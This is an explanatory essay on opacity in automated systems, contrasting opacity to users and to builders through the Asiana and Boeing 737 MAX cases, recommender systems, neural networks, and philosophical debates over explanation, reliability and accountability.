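# Opacity to users and opacity to builders in aircraft, recommender systems and neural networks, and what explanation and accountability require

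## What opacity is, and to whom a system is opaque

A system is opaque to a person who cannot learn what they need to know about why it does what it does. Paul Humphreys, a philosopher of science, popularized the term in the 2000s when he wrote about computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to follow. Writers on technology now apply it to software that decides on loans, orders the posts in a feed or writes text. Much of the argument about such software depends on whether it is opaque to its users, to the people it makes decisions about, or to the engineers who built it.

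A pilot may be unable to explain an aircraft's behaviour even when its builders could. In July 2013 an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and crashed. The pilot told investigators he was "astonished" that the autothrottle, which controls engine power, had not kept the speed up, FlightGlobal reported. The autothrottle had gone into "hold", a state in which it does not maintain speed, while the aircraft was in one particular autopilot mode. The ground instructor who had taught the pilot had met the same behaviour three times and "still didn't understand it". Boeing's engineers could have explained it, since the aircraft and its systems had behaved as designed, according to an account of the findings by the pilots' association AOPA. The US accident investigator, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), named the crew's handling of the approach as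 the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included the complexity of these systems, which Boeing's documentation had described inadequately.

An engineer who works on ranking at a social media platform could explain only part of why a user was shown a particular video. The engineer can look up what the company wants its recommender system (the software that selects and orders items for each user) to aim for and which signals it may use, even if the user cannot. But the estimate that this user would watch this video typically comes from a trained model, and the engineer may have no reason to give for that estimate except that the model produced it.

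The developer of a language model is in an even worse position. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in April 2025 that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work", and that people outside the field are often surprised and alarmed to learn this.

### Definitions

Most later discussion starts from the definition in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009), which covers processes of any kind. A process is epistemically opaque to a person X at a time t if there is some epistemically relevant element of the process that X does not know at t. It is *essentially* opaque to X if X's nature makes it impossible to know all such elements. A simulation that performs more calculations than any group of people could reproduce is essentially opaque to humans.

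What makes an element "relevant"? Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds a dilemma here. Cut a climate simulation into large pieces, say one solution of the equations for each moment, and scientists do know a good deal about the pieces, so the simulation is not opaque after all. Cut it into single additions and it is doubtful that every one of them matters. (Kathleen Creel's distinction between knowing an algorithm, knowing the code and knowing a particular run deals with a related problem.)

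Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, had already proposed a way to specify the relevant elements. They treat the process as an argument from inputs to a result, which they call a justification, and the elements as its steps. The process is opaque to X at time t when X lacks access to the steps and cannot survey them all. X lacks access if, for example, the machine generates and discards steps faster than X can take them in. Even with every step laid out, X cannot survey the argument if it is too long to check.

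Both definitions refer to a person X and a time t, so opacity is a relation and not a property of a machine. Calling an autothrottle opaque is incomplete without saying to whom and when. Durán and Formanek give the example of a trivial program that prints "hello world". Running it is not opaque to someone who already knows how the processor's circuits work, because that person can justify every step and may take the familiar ones for granted. Humphreys makes a similar remark about proofs, where one mathematician needs a step that another finds too obvious to include.

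People sometimes call a system opaque without saying to whom. Beisbart suggests reading this as "opaque to a human being, or a scientist, of average ability", which keeps opacity relative to someone and specifies who. Alvarado (2021) raises a deeper objection in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning does not come from anyone's limits and would remain if those limits were reduced. If this is right, it counts against accounts that trace all opacity to ignorance or lack of skill. It is less of a problem for defining opacity relative to a person, since a process that is opaque to everybody is still opaque to each person.

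Beisbart's other complaint matters more for neural networks. Durán and Formanek's version is about checking whether a computation is correct, and a person can do that without understanding its outcome. The developer of a network can record every number it computes, and each multiplication is easy to verify. But someone who checked all the arithmetic might still not know why the network rejected a loan. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity, reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) describes only part of the difficulty when it observes that neither end-users nor engineers can currently survey the steps behind a language model's output in real time. Beisbart proposes that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it hard to know and to understand why its outcomes arise, which comes closer to what the pilot wanted.

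### Two ways of sorting opacity

Jenna Burrell, in a 2016 article on machine-learning algorithms, classifies opacity by its cause. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, call her three forms "intentional", "illiterate" and "intrinsic". Opacity is intentional when a company conceals how its system works to protect its commercial interests. It is illiterate when the details are incomprehensible to anyone without technical training. It is intrinsic when the mathematics of machine learning, at the scale it operates, doesn't match the way people reason, so that even people with technical training can't understand the system.

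Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who cannot understand the system and whether the opacity could be removed. In "shallow" opacity, or opacity to users, the users or the people a decision concerns cannot see how the system reached its output, but the institution that runs it could find out. "Standard" or "black box" opacity, or opacity to builders, extends to the experts, who cannot say why the system gives its outputs. "Deep" opacity is the kind that no expert could remove. In Müller's example, nobody can guarantee that a set of anonymised data will never reveal a given fact about a given person, because nobody knows what future methods will extract from it or what other data someone will combine it with.

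Burrell's secrecy falls under Müller's shallow opacity, and her mismatch of scale under his standard opacity. Technical illiteracy fits less well. It belongs with shallow opacity because it affects users while builders understand the system, but Müller describes shallow opacity as something a party in power decides, and a bank could decide to publish its entire scoring code without most of its customers being able to understand it. Deep opacity has no counterpart in Burrell's list. It concerns what someone might one day learn from a body of data, rather than why a system did what it did, and it bears mainly on privacy.

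Burrell classifies opacity by cause, so one system can have several of her forms at once. Cobbe and colleagues give the example of a model that a firm keeps secret as intellectual property and that would be incomprehensible even if the firm disclosed it. They also add a form missing from both schemes, "unwitting" opacity, which occurs when the people responsible for a system never thought to record how they designed or used it.

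The cause of a system's opacity determines the remedy. *Sources of Opacity in Computer Systems* (Mann, Crook and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes eight sources and suggests measures against each. Law, reverse engineering or a whistle-blower can defeat concealment. Education and explanations tailored to the audience help when people lack the skills to understand a system. If the last people who understood an old COBOL program have retired, the firm has to reconstruct the lost knowledge or replace the program. None of these measures does much for a network that stores information in a form foreign to human concepts, where researchers need tools that translate it. Mann and colleagues suggest asking first whether someone is hiding the system's workings, and then whether the relevant experts understand it. If a law requires disclosure of a system that its own builders do not understand, the disclosure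 will be truthful but incomplete.

### Why builders hide detail

A good deal of engineering consists of concealment. Programmers write software so that each part shows the others only what they need, a practice known as information hiding, and Durán and Formanek point out that this creates some opacity even where the engineering is sound. Interface designers likewise show the public only what it needs. The French sociologist Bruno Latour called the general phenomenon "blackboxing". He argued that once a machine runs reliably, people attend to its inputs and outputs and forget the work inside, so technology becomes more obscure as it becomes more successful.

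Hiding a system's details from its users is usually a benefit. A passenger has no use for the logic of autothrottle modes, and a pilot who had to attend to every line of flight software could not fly. Hiding a detail becomes a problem when users need it to do their part. The Asiana crew, whose job on the approach included watching the airspeed, needed to know that the autothrottle would stop holding speed in a certain mode.

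### How a trained network gets its behaviour

With a trained neural network the builders have much less to hide or reveal, because they did not write the part that matters. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers x₁, x₂ and so on from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f. Its output is

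f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b).

Programmers write this much, and anyone with a little mathematics can read it. They do not choose the weights, which usually start out as random numbers. During training the network produces an output for an example, and a procedure measures how far that output is from the one wanted. Call this error L. The procedure then works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower L, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

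w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After a very large number of repetitions the outputs are good, and the weights are whatever values made them good.

In the first and longest phase of training, a language model's examples are stretches of text, and its task is to predict what comes next. Other systems learn from feedback on a broad goal. Müller's example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play the board game Go from whether it won each game, without feedback on individual moves.

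Nobody writes down a rule for answering a question or translating a sentence at any point in this process. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes the company's models as learning their own strategies for solving problems, which are encoded in the billions of computations behind every word and "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Somebody decided that the autothrottle should stop holding speed in a certain mode, and an investigator can ask that person's employer why, but nobody made the corresponding decision in a network. Networks are also large and tend to spread one concept across many units, which makes it even harder to work out afterwards what the weights do.

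### Explanation and justification

A person who asks "why?" may want an explanation or a justification. An explanation is an account of what caused an output or event. A justification gives the reasons that make a decision, or the choice to deploy a system, acceptable. Müller thinks the worry about opacity usually comes from wanting a justification. When a bank's computer rejects a credit card application, the applicant wants to know whether the bank used fair criteria, and a list of causes answers that only indirectly.

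Explaining a decision is different from justifying it. "The model marked you down because of your postcode" may be an accurate explanation, but if the postcode stands in for ethnicity, that explanation shows that the decision was unjustified. Conversely, a bank might defend its scoring system by pointing to its error rates and a working appeals procedure, without being able to say what caused any single score. Whether such a defence is good enough is one of the main points in dispute.

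Durán and Formanek use "justification" more narrowly, to mean the grounds for believing that a computed result is correct. A credit score can be justified in their sense, because the computer calculated it correctly, even when the refusal of credit based on it is indefensible. Müller quotes their definition as though it covered his whole concern, but it covers only part of it.

In Müller's view, how much justification people want depends on the stakes. They want a great deal in a courtroom or for a safety-critical system, and a modest amount for a restaurant recommendation. He does not ask for complete transparency, which human decision-makers could not supply either. The people who based a decision on the software must give the reasons for it, and he does not expect the software to do so.

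### Accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, which is a person or an organisation, and a forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The paper is about European government, but writers on algorithms have since borrowed from it.

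Bovens insists on the last condition because an actor who faces no possible consequences is merely providing information. The consequences can be informal, such as public disgrace, and they need not come from the forum itself. Many audit offices, for example, can expose waste but must leave action to a parliament. The NTSB similarly investigates and makes recommendations but leaves enforcement to others. On this model, transparency alone is not enough for accountability, because a company can publish documents that no particular forum ever examines.

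In this model of accountability, the actor is never the machine, and the actor must account for its own conduct, which covers more than the machine's workings. The developer of a language model may be unable to say why the model produced a certain sentence but still be able to say what it trained the model on, how it tested it and why it thought the results good enough for release. Cobbe and colleagues, who build on Bovens, argue that problems with automated decisions often begin outside the model, for instance in the purpose for which an organisation uses it.

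### Who knows, who could know and who cannot

The table shows to whom each of the three systems is opaque. "Could know" means that the knowledge exists and the person would have it if someone taught or disclosed it to them.

| | Users | Builders | Regulators | Affected persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Aircraft** | Could know: pilots, through training and manuals | Know | Could know, from design records and tests | Could know, usually from an accident report |
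| **Recommender system** | Could know the company's aims and rules; cannot at present know why a trained model scored an item as it did | Know the aims and rules; cannot at present fully account for the trained model's scores | Could know what the builder knows, where the law gives access | Could know as much as users |
| **Large language model** | Could know how the builder trained and tested it; cannot at present know why it gave a particular output | Know the data, the method and the test results; cannot at present fully explain a particular output | Could know what the builder knows | Could know as much as users |

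In the aircraft row, "know" applies to the manufacturer as an organisation. No single engineer understands a whole airliner, and each relies on colleagues whose work they could not check. Humphreys considers this kind of divided knowledge and holds that opacity in computation has a very different source. Boeing can assemble people who together understand the autothrottle, but an AI developer cannot do the same for a particular output of its model, because its staff lack the necessary knowledge even collectively.

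Writers disagree about how long "at present" will last. Müller describes standard opacity as something an expert may overcome, and Amodei wrote in the same essay that recent advances had opened the possibility of success at interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) is more pessimistic. It holds that virtually all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in practice, because they have too many parts for anyone to examine, and also in principle, because the system itself forms the patterns it works with. The second claim is harder to establish, because the fact that a system formed its own patterns explains why nobody knew them at the outset but doesn't settle whether somebody could discover them later.

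## The view that opacity is a choice made by those who hold the knowledge

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, rejects the claim, sometimes made by people who build and sell software, that nobody can really know why it does what it does. He argues that somebody wanted the system for a purpose, and must have had reasons for judging it good enough and putting it to use. Those reasons may be poor, but a court or a regulator can demand to hear them. When outsiders cannot find out why a system treats them as it does, Kroll blames the power of the people who control it, and he thinks that talk of technical complexity mostly distracts from this.

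### What Kroll would demand

Kroll wants policy to require those people to disclose the assumptions behind a system, their design choices and their reasons for judging it adequate. An investigator would ask who set the requirements, which alternatives the designers considered and why they rejected them, and whether the harm would have followed from any design or only from the one they chose. Kroll calls this kind of knowledge *intensional*, a term from logic for defining a collection by a rule instead of listing its members. He pairs it with *extensional* knowledge, which comes from measuring a system's inputs and outputs.

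Outsiders who cannot get a system's design records often have to rely on measuring its outputs, and they can learn a lot this way. Reporters at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use in bail decisions, and found that it wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

Kroll worries that explanations of individual outputs mislead. A wrong answer can come with an explanation as plausible as a right one, and people already tend to trust answers that come from a machine. An explanation of one decision also leaves out what happens across many. No arrestee could have discovered the disparity in the COMPAS scores from an account of their own score, however accurate. And when a person makes a decision, such as a loan officer refusing a loan, we ask for the grounds, not for the neural mechanism behind it.

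Kroll also rejects the defence that nobody could have foreseen what a system would do. Some legal scholars compare the harms of automated decisions to pollution, a side effect that the law should manage as best it can. Kroll thinks this "pre-apologizes" for failure. Doctors cannot foresee every outcome either, and we still hold them to a standard of care. What counts as foreseeable also depends on whom the designers ask. He suggests that the spread of fake news on social media may have surprised programmers, but that activists and journalism scholars could have foreseen it.

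His example of how to do better is aviation, where manufacturers give robust guarantees of safety and performance even though aircraft systems are also complex. They begin with *invariants*, properties that must hold whatever happens. One invariant might be that when a pilot moves a control, the matching surface on the wing or tail always moves. The designers may then fit several actuators so that the surface still moves if one fails. In safety-critical work, engineers also write an assurance case, a document that should convince a sceptical expert that the system operates as intended.

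The paper came out on 15 October 2018. Two weeks later a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the Java Sea, after a chain of events that started with one faulty sensor.

### The 737 MAX

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes in detail how the aircraft came to have that weakness. The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report after an 18-month investigation, so it is not a bipartisan finding. It is based largely on Boeing's own emails and design documents, but Boeing disputes parts of it.

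In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus. It believed it had no time to design a new aircraft, so it decided to put larger engines on the existing 737. The 737 sits too low for them to fit in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, extra thrust now tended to push it higher still, which could lead to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In one manoeuvre required for certification, the control column also slackened when the rules called for smooth resistance. Boeing considered adding small metal vanes to the wings, but found that they did not solve the problem and turned to software.

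The software was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. A sensor near the nose measures the angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When the angle gets too high, MCAS automatically moves the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The MAX had two of these sensors, one on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time and switched between them from flight to flight. If the sensor in use wrongly indicated a high angle, MCAS would keep pushing the nose down until the pilots worked out how to disable it.

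Boeing had already built a more conservative version of MCAS for an Air Force tanker. It used at least two sensors, moved the stabilizer only once per activation, and stopped if the pilot pulled back on the stick.

At first the MAX's version of MCAS was also fairly weak. It worked only at high speeds, in conditions that airline pilots rarely meet, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. Then test pilots found that the aircraft handled badly near a stall at lower speeds too, so in March 2016 Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

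The programme's leaders approved the redesign on the morning of 30 March. A few hours later Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, emailed the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft in the US, to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the pilots' manual and training material. He wrote that MCAS was "completely transparent to the flight crew", meaning that they would never notice it, and that it operated only far outside normal flight. The FAA official, who did not know about the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner himself knew about the redesign. According to the pilots' unions at American and Southwest, their members learned what MCAS could do only after the first crash.

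Boeing had a commercial reason for saying little. It had told airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could move to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and anything that looked new put that promise at risk. An entry in Boeing's compliance database reads, "Every new buzzword represents a company and airline cost." The minutes of a 2013 meeting contain a warning that there might be "greater certification and training impact" if Boeing emphasized that MCAS was a new function. The employees agreed to use the name MCAS only inside the company and to describe the system to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, which earlier 737s already had.

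In its safety case, Boeing assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, the pilots would take it for a runaway stabilizer, a fault they had trained for, and deal with it within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one Boeing test pilot took about that long. Another took more than ten seconds and found the result "catastrophic", which in FAA usage means multiple deaths and normally the loss of the aircraft. Boeing repeated the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that anyone sent it to the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, and no rule specifically required Boeing to do so.

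Some engineers did ask the right questions. In December 2015, one asked whether a single sensor failure could defeat MCAS. In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the angle reading was faulty, and a colleague replied that MCAS would shut down immediately.

On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor on Lion Air flight 610 set off MCAS more than twenty times in about six minutes while the pilots tried to keep the nose up. All 189 people on board died. Neither Boeing's first bulletin to pilots after the crash nor the FAA's emergency directive the next day mentioned MCAS. Boeing explained the system to airlines on 10 November. On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. The two crashes led to investigations and lawsuits around the world.

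Boeing denies that it hid MCAS. Its lawyers told the committee that employees had repeatedly disclosed the system to the FAA, foreign regulators and customers, and had described it as new. Some evidence supports this. A 2014 Boeing presentation to Southwest included two slides on MCAS, and the committee's staff accept that the FAA knew the system existed. They object to how Boeing described it, but concede that it is hard to know whether the omissions were deliberate deception or bad judgement.

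Dennis Muilenburg, then the chief executive, gave the committee a different defence. He said that a manual should contain what pilots need to fly the aircraft, and that more detail does not help them. That is sound as a general rule, but Boeing had given the pilots four seconds to respond when MCAS went wrong, and had withheld the fact that MCAS existed. One page in the manual would have told them. The case strongly supports Kroll's view, because Boeing's files already contained every fact the pilots lacked.

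### Who at Boeing knew

It is less clear that any one person held all those facts. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer of the MAX, confirmed in a 2020 interview with the committee's staff that when he signed off on MCAS he had not known that it relied on a single sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond. The programme's general manager had not heard about the test pilot's response time either. Teal explained that no engineers reported directly to him, because each speciality reported to its own head.

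A builder is an organisation, and its members can be unaware of what their colleagues know. The engineer who asked about the single sensor understood enough to be worried, but the man whose approval counted did not know that MCAS had only one. An international panel of aviation authorities found that the FAA, too, had received information about MCAS in fragments, through groups that did not talk to each other.

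This casts some doubt on Kroll's premise that whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for its purpose. Someone at Boeing did sign off on the aircraft, but when the committee's staff asked Teal whether it had been safe, he said, in effect, that Boeing had followed its process and the process had ended in certification. The case also supports Kroll in one respect, because if Boeing had required Teal to write down why MCAS was acceptable with one sensor, he would at least have had to find out that it had only one.

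But writing things down was not enough either. The ten-second result was in all six of those documents, and at least four of the Boeing employees authorized to do certification work on the FAA's behalf had prepared, approved or received copies of them. Kroll allows for this kind of failure when he writes that a system can stay opaque even when the necessary data are available, because the authorities who should act on the data do not.

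### Getting hold of the records

Most people have no congressional committee to demand documents for them and must go to court. In 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the American insurer UnitedHealth, as Becker's reported in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. They allege that UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict to refuse payment for care after a hospital stay. The insurer had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make such decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict is used to decide on coverage.

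In March 2026 a magistrate judge gave the families much of what Kroll's investigator would ask for. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve, and whether they designed it to replace physicians' judgement. UnitedHealth must also name the people who designed and approved the program and the members of its internal AI review board, and hand over any projections of what it would save on this kind of care by buying naviHealth, the company behind nH Predict.

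The judge exempted from disclosure the source code, the data, the rules and the medical guidelines on which the program is based. Kroll would have little objection, since he regards disclosure of code as neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. The judge's reason was narrower. The surviving claims concern a broken contract, and she was not persuaded that the code was relevant to whether UnitedHealth kept its promise. A patient who wanted to know why the program produced a particular result might well need the code. The judge left the question of whether nH Predict made any coverage decisions for later in the case.

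She did mention some extensional evidence. A Senate investigation had found that UnitedHealth's rate of refusals for this kind of care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase is a reason to ask questions, but it cannot show whether the program, a change of policy or pressure on staff was the cause. The records she ordered might show which of these was responsible.

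They have been slow to come. The order gave UnitedHealth 21 days, and the court later extended the deadline (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026). In August the two sides were still arguing over whether the insurer could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition*, 2026). Even when the law supports them, affected people may wait years for knowledge the company has had all along.

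### Keeping records for review

A court can compel a company to produce only the records that somebody kept. Kroll believes that information about the design process "almost always exists". Cobbe and colleagues are less confident because of what they call unwitting opacity, where the people responsible never thought to keep a record, perhaps not realising that anybody would need one. In such cases, a regulator will find no records even though nobody is hiding anything.

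Boeing may have provided a small example of opacity by choice. In June 2016 its engineers and pilots discussed repeated mistaken activations of MCAS and concluded that they would be no worse than a single one. Boeing later told the FAA that this reasoning was in an email summarising the meeting and not in the formal certification records. Perhaps someone decided to leave it out, or perhaps no one thought to include it. Either way, a reviewer who read those records would not have learned that the question had come up.

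As a remedy, Cobbe and colleagues propose *reviewability*, which means organising automated decisions from the start so that someone can later check how they were made. They take the idea from English administrative law, under which courts review what public authorities do. Judges check whether an official made a decision properly, which includes considering everything relevant, ignoring everything irrelevant, and not handing the decision over entirely to somebody else. They do not usually ask whether the decision was right, and officials have no general duty to give reasons.

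Much of this applies to machine learning even if nobody understands the model. A reviewer checking for irrelevant considerations can look at the factors the designers selected, the data they trained the model on and the information entered about the applicant who is complaining. The records therefore have to cover more than the model. Cobbe and colleagues start with the commissioning of the system, including its stated purpose, any risk assessment and the contracts with suppliers, and continue through the building of the model and its daily use to any later audit. For each stage, the organisation should work out in advance who might demand an account, and of what.

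Proponents of this view want records that are accurate, no more detailed than their purpose requires, and understandable to the people who will read them. A court assigning liability may need information that is useless to a patient. They do not want organisations to record everything, because logging every decision in full raises privacy problems, and a company can hide an awkward fact in a mass of documents as effectively as by withholding it.

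Unwitting opacity is hard to reconcile with the claim that opacity is always a choice, because nobody chose it. Kroll could reply that accepted practice is to document systems that significantly affect people, and that an organisation is at fault if it doesn't. That is a reasonable view of who is to blame, but the record is still missing.

### Passing tests without knowing why

A harder case for Kroll is an organisation that has kept every record he could want. A lender might train a neural network to judge applicants and publish the network's purpose, the source of the data, the alternatives it rejected and the results of a long series of tests. A regulator who reads all of this will know why the lender trusts the network, but neither of them will know why the network passes the tests. Boeing's engineers, by contrast, could have traced each movement of the stabilizer to a rule that somebody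 had written.

Kroll underrates this difference. He calls any inability to explain why a certain person saw a certain online ad "merely a design choice", and points out that because computers are deterministic, engineers can build any system to reproduce exactly what it did before. Both remarks are fair if the trouble is that nobody kept a log. But if a trained model selected the ad, the company may not be able to tell, even from a perfect log, what about that person led to the selection.

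One of Kroll's own examples suggests that opacity to builders can matter even when the tests are good. A credit model might learn that well-dressed borrowers tend to have higher incomes and so to be better risks. The correlation could be strong, but nice clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and applicants could learn to dress for the occasion. Kroll says that reviewers should reject such a model when they validate it. They can do that easily if "quality of clothing" is on a list of inputs. If the network works from video interviews, however, clothing appears on no list, and the network may or may not have learned to use it. A reviewer who suspects that it has can show the network the same applicant in different suits, which is the kind of experiment Kroll recommends, but a reviewer without that suspicion has no reason to run the test.

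In his paper, Kroll writes that it may often be unnecessary to understand a system's precise mechanisms, so long as its makers have done good science. But he also wants them to make sure that the system captures robust mechanisms, preferably causal ones, and not chance correlations. With a trained network, it is hard to see how anyone could be sure of that without learning a good deal about its precise mechanisms.

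He accepts that learning methods are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, and that organisations too often apply them to data without asking what the result should capture. But he calls the resulting barrier "illusory" and blames the organisation, which chose to put it there, perhaps out of laziness. He argues that if an organisation harms people by deploying inadequate technology, we should call that malpractice, but only if more responsible behaviour would have avoided the harm.

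This is a persuasive account of who must answer. A company that doesn't know how its network works is aware of this and decided to go ahead anyway, so it is fair to ask why. But Kroll stretches the word "choice" to cover two quite different situations. Boeing could have ended its pilots' ignorance at any time by telling them about MCAS. A network's developer cannot disclose what it has not found out, though it can study the network further, use something simpler, or use nothing at all.

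General-purpose language models raise a further difficulty that Kroll did not address in 2018. His argument depends on someone having judged the system fit for a particular purpose. The developer of such a model cannot list everything that customers will do with it. A hospital or bank that adopts the model has a purpose in mind, but knows even less than the developer about how the model works. Each can give reasons for its own part in the decision, and each may assume that the other has checked the rest.

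It is also unclear what would count as malpractice. Kroll admits that the question of what makes conduct responsible enough is "almost entirely unexplored", and that nobody has settled how to test the inside of a machine-learning system. Doctors commit malpractice when they fall below their profession's existing standard. If every competent developer releases networks it cannot explain, releasing them is the standard, and somebody outside the industry would have to set a higher one.

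## The view that proven reliability can stand in for understanding

A lender that cannot explain why its network passes every test might answer that passing is what matters. Most people who trust a thermometer don't know how it works, and doctors prescribe drugs whose action nobody has fully explained. Several philosophers defend a version of this answer, arguing that a good enough record can justify relying on a system opaque even to its builders. If they are right, a regulator could also supply the standard that Kroll's idea of malpractice lacks, by specifying how good the record has to be.

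### Treating the computation as a black box

Paul Humphreys was an early proponent of this view. Crooked Timber credits him with realising, about thirty years ago, that a neural network could be inscrutable and still be a useful source of knowledge. In a 2004 book he wrote that where scientists cannot remove opacity, they must "abandon the insistence on epistemic transparency" and should instead improve their models by trial and error, treating whatever happens between a model and its solutions "as a black box". By 2009 he was describing computers as "superior, non-human, epistemic authorities" in a growing number of sciences. He saw a precedent in scientific instruments, since philosophers had long argued about whether users must know what happens inside an instrument to be sure that it shows something real.

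Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, quotes the 2004 passage and disagrees with it. She agrees that a system's record matters, but thinks scientists also need to see into the process to catch results that come from the program rather than the world. One of her examples is the Large Hadron Collider, where detectors register some 600 million particle collisions a second and the software keeps about 100. Physicists there have considered letting a neural network choose which ones to keep, a prospect some of them called "a nightmare". The network might have an excellent record on familiar kinds of collision and still throw away every example of an unfamiliar kind, and nobody would find out because the discarded data would be gone.

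### Computational reliabilism

Durán and Formanek developed the idea into a theory they call *computational reliabilism*. It adapts the work of the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In Goldman's example, a good cup of espresso from an unreliable machine is luck, but one from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next will be good too. Likewise, a researcher is justified in believing the result of a simulation, without having to follow its steps, if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time.

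In Goldman's theory, a process can justify a belief even if the believer has no idea whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek are stricter. They want researchers to give reasons for thinking a simulation is reliable, and they list four sources of such reasons.

The best reasons to trust a simulation usually come from verification and validation. Verification means checking that the program correctly solves the intended equations, and validation means comparing its results with real-world measurements. Researchers can also do a robustness analysis by building several models on different principles and checking whether the results agree. Durán and Formanek describe two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy, one that represented individual people and their contacts and another that represented whole populations linked by travel. They agreed closely on when the epidemic would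 peak, but the population model predicted 5% to 10% more infections. This gives some reason to trust the predicted timing, but less reason to trust the total number of infections.

Programming methods also have track records. A technique that has worked in many earlier projects lends some credibility to the next project that uses it, and programmers learn from known failures what to avoid. The last ground is expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself because experts can be idiosyncratic. But climate scientists have to rely heavily on it, since they often lack the data for a proper validation.

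Each of these grounds needs its own support. If a simulation depends on random numbers, for example, its results are worthless when the program that generates the numbers is faulty, so somebody has to check that program, using methods that somebody else has checked. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of checks ends. The 2026 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013) treats this as a weakness. But chemists who calibrate one thermometer against another are in the same position, and this doesn't stop them from doing chemistry. The more practical worry is that most of the chain does not exist yet for a very new kind of system.

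### Why accuracy is not enough

A reliabilist can accept that a high test score doesn't settle everything. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends reliabilism to machine learning and discusses at length a network that nobody should believe despite its excellent score. In 2016 the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs to tell criminals from non-criminals by their faces. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. When they retrained it with the labels shuffled at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it had originally picked up a real difference between the two sets of photographs.

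Durán objects that criminality depends on laws and social circumstances, and that no serious body of knowledge connects it to the distance between a person's eyes. He therefore sorts the signs of reliability into three types: technical performance, which includes accuracy; how well the system fits established science; and whether it survives debate, testing and replication by other people. The face classifier does well on the first but fails the second.

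He also thinks that looking inside the network would not have helped, because knowing which features produced the score would not show that the score means anything. This is less convincing, because he concedes in a footnote that a defender of transparency could have looked inside to show that the network was ignoring everything scientifically relevant. Evidence that it was responding to a difference in how the two groups had posed, for example, would have ended the discussion faster than an argument about the sociology of crime.

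A program can also be reliable in some places and not in others, so its record in one hospital system is evidence about how it will perform in similar hospitals. IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, according to Durán, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its recommendations matched the judgement of local doctors.

### The argument from medicine

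The philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for this view in 2019, using examples from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for half a century although nobody is certain why. Treatments based on plausible explanations, meanwhile, have harmed and even killed people. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Researchers expected large doses of beta-carotene to protect people at high risk of lung cancer, but in a trial, those who took it with a form of vitamin A developed more cancer than those who did not.

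London concludes that when we know little about causes, careful testing deserves more trust than explanation. A hospital that rejects an accurate system for a simpler, less accurate one will miss diagnoses, and he calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice". Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) argue in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* that a preference for the accurate black box could itself be lethal, because a system helps patients only through what doctors and patients make of its output.

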